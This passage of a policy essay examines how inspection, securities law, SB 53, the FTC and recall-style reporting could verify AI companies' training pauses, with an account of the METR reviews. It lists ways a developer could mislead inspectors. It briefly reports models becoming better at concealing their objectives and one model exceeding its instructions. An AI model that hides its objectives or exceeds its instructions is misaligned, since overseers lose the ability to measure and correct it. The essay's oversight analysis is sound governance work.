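Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. In thezvi's view, Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover this, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did. The January decision on whether to extend the delay will be a smaller test of the same commitment. If Anthropic publishes its standard before it decides, outsiders can compare the decision with it. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a January start meant that the safety work had succeeded or that the company had lost patience.

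## How law and outside inspection can make a halt informative

Inspectors could check much of what AI companies said about their training pauses in 2026. Several laws also punish false statements about safety, though a large AI company could earn back some of the fines within half an hour.

### What an outsider would have to verify

A company that announces a pause in training is asking people to believe several things, and each leaves different records.

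| What to verify | Records or access that would show it | How a company could mislead an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The company had planned to do the work | Chip reservations, budgets and schedules dated before the halt | Padding the schedule in advance |
| The work stopped | Logs of every large job on its computers; bills from data centres | Running the job under another name or on rented computers |
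| The company didn't just move the resources to similar work | Computing time and staff by project, before and during the halt | Labelling capability research as safety research |
| It met its conditions before resuming | Conditions written before the results came in; all test results, including failures; permission to test the repairs | Rewriting the conditions, or showing only the best results |

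An inspector who arrives after the announcement may struggle to establish that the company had planned the work it says it halted, because the company decides which old documents to show. A developer could avoid this problem by filing its training schedule with an auditor every quarter, before it knows whether it will halt. It could still list training runs it didn't intend to carry out, but then it would have to reserve chips it didn't need or explain why it hadn't reserved any. Companies that rent out chips also keep their own records of what a developer ordered.

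Checking that pretraining has stopped should be easier. A large run uses a huge number of chips for weeks, so it would be hard to hide from someone who can read the logs.

It is harder to tell whether the company has moved the work elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes laws to slow the whole American industry, considers how auditors could track a developer's use of computing power. A developer could generate training data before a limit begins and use it afterwards, or get an outside company to generate the data and send it back. An inspector checking one company's halt would face the same tricks. To counter them, AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and would give auditors the same access as privileged employees so they could check. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might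 be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its 14-day rule on using new models. Most research probably serves both safety and capabilities. AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results of anything they count towards a safety quota. A company that counted capability research towards the quota would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, making the safety research less useful. The group would start with a quota of about 5% of computing power, low enough for cheating to do little damage, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the system worked.

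Even an honest company may be unable to show that it has met its conditions. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An inspector with full access to the test results would have the same difficulty.

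### What outside reviewers could confirm in 2026

Two reviews that year show how much access AI companies were willing to give. The non-profit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the staffing and interviews. METR and Redwood Research also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

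| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 12 August to 29 October | 21 July to 11 August |
| **Reviewers** | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people | One person from each organisation |
| **Access** | Data on training, computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models; about 15 interviews | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site |
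| **Control of publication** | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could say that it had | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently say that it had |
| **What the public received** | A long report without most of the key evidence | A broad summary of a 61-page report |

Neither review confirmed a halt. METR finished its review at Anthropic on 29 October, so it could not have confirmed that pretraining stayed on hold through November. The two researchers who reviewed OpenAI were probably there during part of the summer pause, but their job was to test the monitoring system. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they found, so their review isn't evidence that OpenAI was ready to resume training.

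The Anthropic review shows what an inspector can learn by comparing a company's private and public statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An inspector could compare the announcement of a halt with internal schedules in the same way.

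METR also showed that a reviewer can disagree with a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though they give it free use of their models.

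But readers can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose that, and to publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. If the reviewers can't mention the redactions, as at OpenAI, readers can't tell whether a short summary means there was little to find. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future.

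### Evaluators with employee-level access

Anthropic has begun to keep Amodei's September promise to admit embedded evaluators, a promise Sam Altman matched for OpenAI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, by mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers office space, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week review.

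The publication terms are better than those of either earlier review. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's assessments and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe what was removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic has also set up two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

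OpenAI's summer pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. The pilot ended a month before he made that promise, and it gave two people three weeks of escorted access. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* describes the pilot as a trial of what deep access could look like.

Anthropic compares its arrangement, which gives independent researchers employee-level access, to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a general audit, but six people could check a single pause, because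 they would need only the schedule, the computing logs and the conditions for resuming.

A bank also can't ask its inspectors to leave, whereas Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily. WPXI reported that Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators and testing by government agencies or third parties that those agencies license. If Congress did so, a developer couldn't end the inspection when it decided to resume work.

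### When a false claim about a halt is illegal

Securities law gives Anthropic its strongest legal reason to describe the training delay truthfully. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company if its prospectus contained a false statement that mattered to investors, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Each can claim the shares' fall in value from the offering price, less any part the company shows had another cause.

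Anthropic raised $81 billion at $83 a share. If a false statement in the prospectus cut the price to $75, the buyers could claim nearly $8 billion. At the 30 November closing price of $106.45, they could claim nothing under this section, because the shares were worth more than they paid. A company is therefore safest from these claims while investors value its shares above the offering price.

A separate rule, 10b-5, covers false statements about any shares, including those of unlisted companies such as OpenAI. It would apply to Amodei's November essay as well as to the prospectus. Investors have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Deliberate fraud can also bring criminal fines of up to $25 million for a company and up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

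Under both provisions, the false statement must be important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. A six-week delay that costs 0.03% of a company's value might not meet that test, although a court could decide that investors cared about being lied to about safety. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague statements like "we take safety seriously". A company that gives dates and describes exactly what it has stopped is easier to sue if the statement is false, so its statement deserves more trust.

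The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that deceive customers about something that affects what they buy. Falsely announcing a pause might count, since some customers choose an AI company for its caution. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deception. It first gets an order against the company, and can then seek up to about $53,000 for each violation of that order, which can add up when the company has many customers. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The threat of a fine is much more serious for a company that is already under an order.

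California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developers of frontier AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

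But SB 53 doesn't require a company to report a halt or the end of one, so OpenAI's 22 days of silence after it resumed training would not in itself have broken the law. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

The law also bars a company from punishing employees who assess or manage safety risks if those employees tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer who schedules training runs may not be covered, even though they would be among the first to know that a pause was fake.

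Brundage proposes paying people who expose false claims about AI safety, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already does for financial fraud. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Rewards work best on deceptions that many employees can recognise. In the earlier example, 200 employees each had a 1% chance of exposing a fake delay, which made exposure 87% likely. If a reward doubled each person's chance, exposure would be 98% likely. But if only five managers knew that the company had never planned to train in November, doubling their chances would raise the likelihood of exposure from about 5% to 10%.

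### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. These could make a halt more informative if the auditor saw the company's plans beforehand, but they would add little if the auditor checked only whether the company had the right documents.

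The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its questions. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they are less useful for checking a training run that hasn't begun.

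Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission treats a broken public promise as possible deception, as it has long done with privacy policies.

To see how well such penalties deter a fake halt, suppose that a company announces a pause but secretly carries on working. The pause costs it nothing, and it gains the $250 million benefit in the payoff model unless somebody exposes it. If exposed, it loses that benefit and pays a penalty, F. In millions of dollars, lying pays unless the chance of exposure is above

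250 ÷ (250 + F)

The table applies this to several penalties. It uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, an annual rate of about $67 billion, to show how quickly a company of that size could earn the amount of each penalty. The Boeing row shows what Boeing paid the SEC in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Chance of exposure needed to deter a lie |
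|---|---|---|---|
| California, maximum per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | 99.6% |
| New York, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes | 98.8% |
| Boeing's SEC settlement | $200 million | 26 hours | 56% |
| European Union, 3% of turnover | $2 billion | 11 days | 11% |

The state penalties hardly matter on their own, but the state laws may still be useful because they create records that investors and other regulators can use, and because an exposed company would also face lawsuits and lose customers. The table also shows why inspection and penalties work better together, since even a $2 billion fine deters nobody if there is no chance of exposure.

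### What recall law requires

American law already requires companies to report on one kind of halt in detail. A company that learns its product may have a dangerous defect must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours. If it isn't sure, it can normally investigate for up to ten working days. It can report a possible defect while denying that one exists. Carmakers must notify the road safety regulator, NHTSA, within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect.

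These companies then have to show what they did. A company recalling a household product typically sends the CPSC monthly reports on how many units it has repaired, replaced or refunded, and CPSC staff can visit shops to see whether the product is still on sale. Carmakers report to NHTSA every quarter for at least six quarters. A recall announcement can't show how many products the company will go on to correct. In 2017 the CPSC said that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only 6% of those already in customers' hands.

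The law punishes companies more for failing to report a defect than for the defect itself. Since 2022 the CPSC has been able to seek up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report that the Gree dehumidifiers they had sold in the United States could catch fire. Both later received prison sentences of more than three years. The risk of prison gives a manager a stronger reason to report than the risk of a small fine for the company.

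A similar rule for AI could require a developer to notify a regulator within 24 hours of pausing training for safety reasons, state its conditions for resuming, report on progress every month, and give notice before it restarts. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose its October restart in advance. The regulator could keep the technical details confidential and publish only the dates. This would stop a company from taking credit for a pause that had already ended, though it wouldn't reveal whether the company's motives were good.

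The comparison has limits. A heater has a model number, and a shopper can see whether it is on the shelf, but a developer can avoid the reporting duty by dividing one training run into several smaller projects or by saying that it paused for commercial reasons. The regulator would need to define a pause by something measurable, such as a large fall in the computing power used for training.

### How lawyers can use a halt in court

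A company considering a halt may worry that injured people will use it as an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 partly addresses this. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, people suing over that injury can't use the measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from making things safer.

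In the payoff model, the rule can determine whether an informative halt happens at all. Suppose that without the rule, halting would add $100 million to the damages the company expects to pay. The cost of halting would rise from the original $400 million to $500 million. Halting is worth only $450 million even to a committed firm, so neither type would halt. With the rule, the cost stays at $400 million and only the committed firm halts.

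The protection has several gaps. The injured person can still use the halt for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. Many federal courts don't apply the rule to measures that a regulator ordered, and they often admit a company's internal investigation of an accident. State courts have their own rules. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the state supreme court decided in 1974 that the state's version doesn't apply when people sue over a defective product without alleging negligence.

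The rule's most important gap is that it covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. Suppose a business lost money in December 2026 because GPT-6 Astra exceeded its instructions. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September over similar behaviour, so the rule wouldn't stop the business's lawyers from using the cancellation to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger. A company that halts before anyone gets hurt therefore has less protection than one that waits for an accident, even though the earlier halt is usually better evidence of commitment to safety.

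Legislators could extend the rule to precautionary halts that a company promptly reports to a regulator. They would have to word the extension carefully so that a company couldn't use a past halt to hide proof that it knew about a danger.

### Can inspectors keep a company's secrets?

The most common objection to inspection is that it exposes secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions on this ground in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, full disclosure would increase the danger that METR was studying. It would also hurt Anthropic commercially, as he acknowledged, so outsiders can't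 easily tell whether the company chose its redactions for safety or for commercial reasons.

Evaluators can also leak information by accident. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The Straits Times reported that companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. The reviewers at OpenAI worked on company devices that never left the building.

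These are good reasons to restrict who sees the evidence, but weaker reasons to refuse inspection of a halt. METR had to understand how Anthropic improves its models to explain why progress had sped up, whereas an inspector verifying a pause mainly needs dates and quantities of computing power. The public statement could be simply that the company had reserved a certain number of chips for a run starting on 1 November, and that no run above a stated size took place before 11 January. A competitor would learn roughly when to expect the next model, which Anthropic has already announced, but nothing about how to build it.

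Brundage suggests having neutral auditors vouch for a claim without publishing all the evidence. He also points out that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by sharing information if the law requires every company to share it. SB 53 already lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the full version for five years.

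### Rewarding halts and ordering them

If regulators reward companies for halting, some companies will halt for the reward. Inspection can expose a company that only pretends to stop, but it can't identify one that is indifferent to safety and really does stop because the reward exceeds the cost. Suppose a regulator offers lighter supervision worth $200 million to any company that completes a verified pause. In the payoff model, that is enough to make both committed and indifferent companies halt. The regulator would then relax its supervision without having learned which companies are committed to safety.

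A regulator would do better to reward companies for giving inspectors access than for halting products. A company that lets inspectors see its plans, logs and failed tests is easier to supervise, whatever its motives, and the regulator can reduce its routine paperwork in return. Even if a company indifferent to safety opens its records only to get this reward, the regulator still gets to see them. Rewarding halts makes more sense when the aim is to prevent a particular harm quickly rather than to judge the company's character.

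An order to halt goes further, because it removes the choice that made a halt informative. Imagine again 100 firms, 30 of them committed to safety, each with a product that would do $500 million of harm and cost $400 million to halt. Without an order, only the 30 committed firms halt. An order makes the other 70 halt too, which prevents another $35 billion of harm at a cost of $28 billion in lost profit. Observers can no longer tell which firms are committed, but the public is better off.

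The result depends on how dangerous the products are. If each caused only $200 million of harm, an order to all 100 firms would prevent $20 billion of harm and cost $40 billion. So a government that issues orders needs to measure the danger, and it will depend partly on companies for evidence. AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors for favourable findings, and warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes. The group thinks limits on computing power are less open to that abuse because they would apply equally to every frontier developer.

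Companies would also still have choices that the order didn't cover. If Congress made every developer wait 60 days before using a new model for research, as Amodei proposes, waiting 60 days would show nothing about a company's values. But if a company found a problem on day 59, reported it and waited another month while its competitors went ahead, it would be giving up a month of using the model for research that the law allowed.
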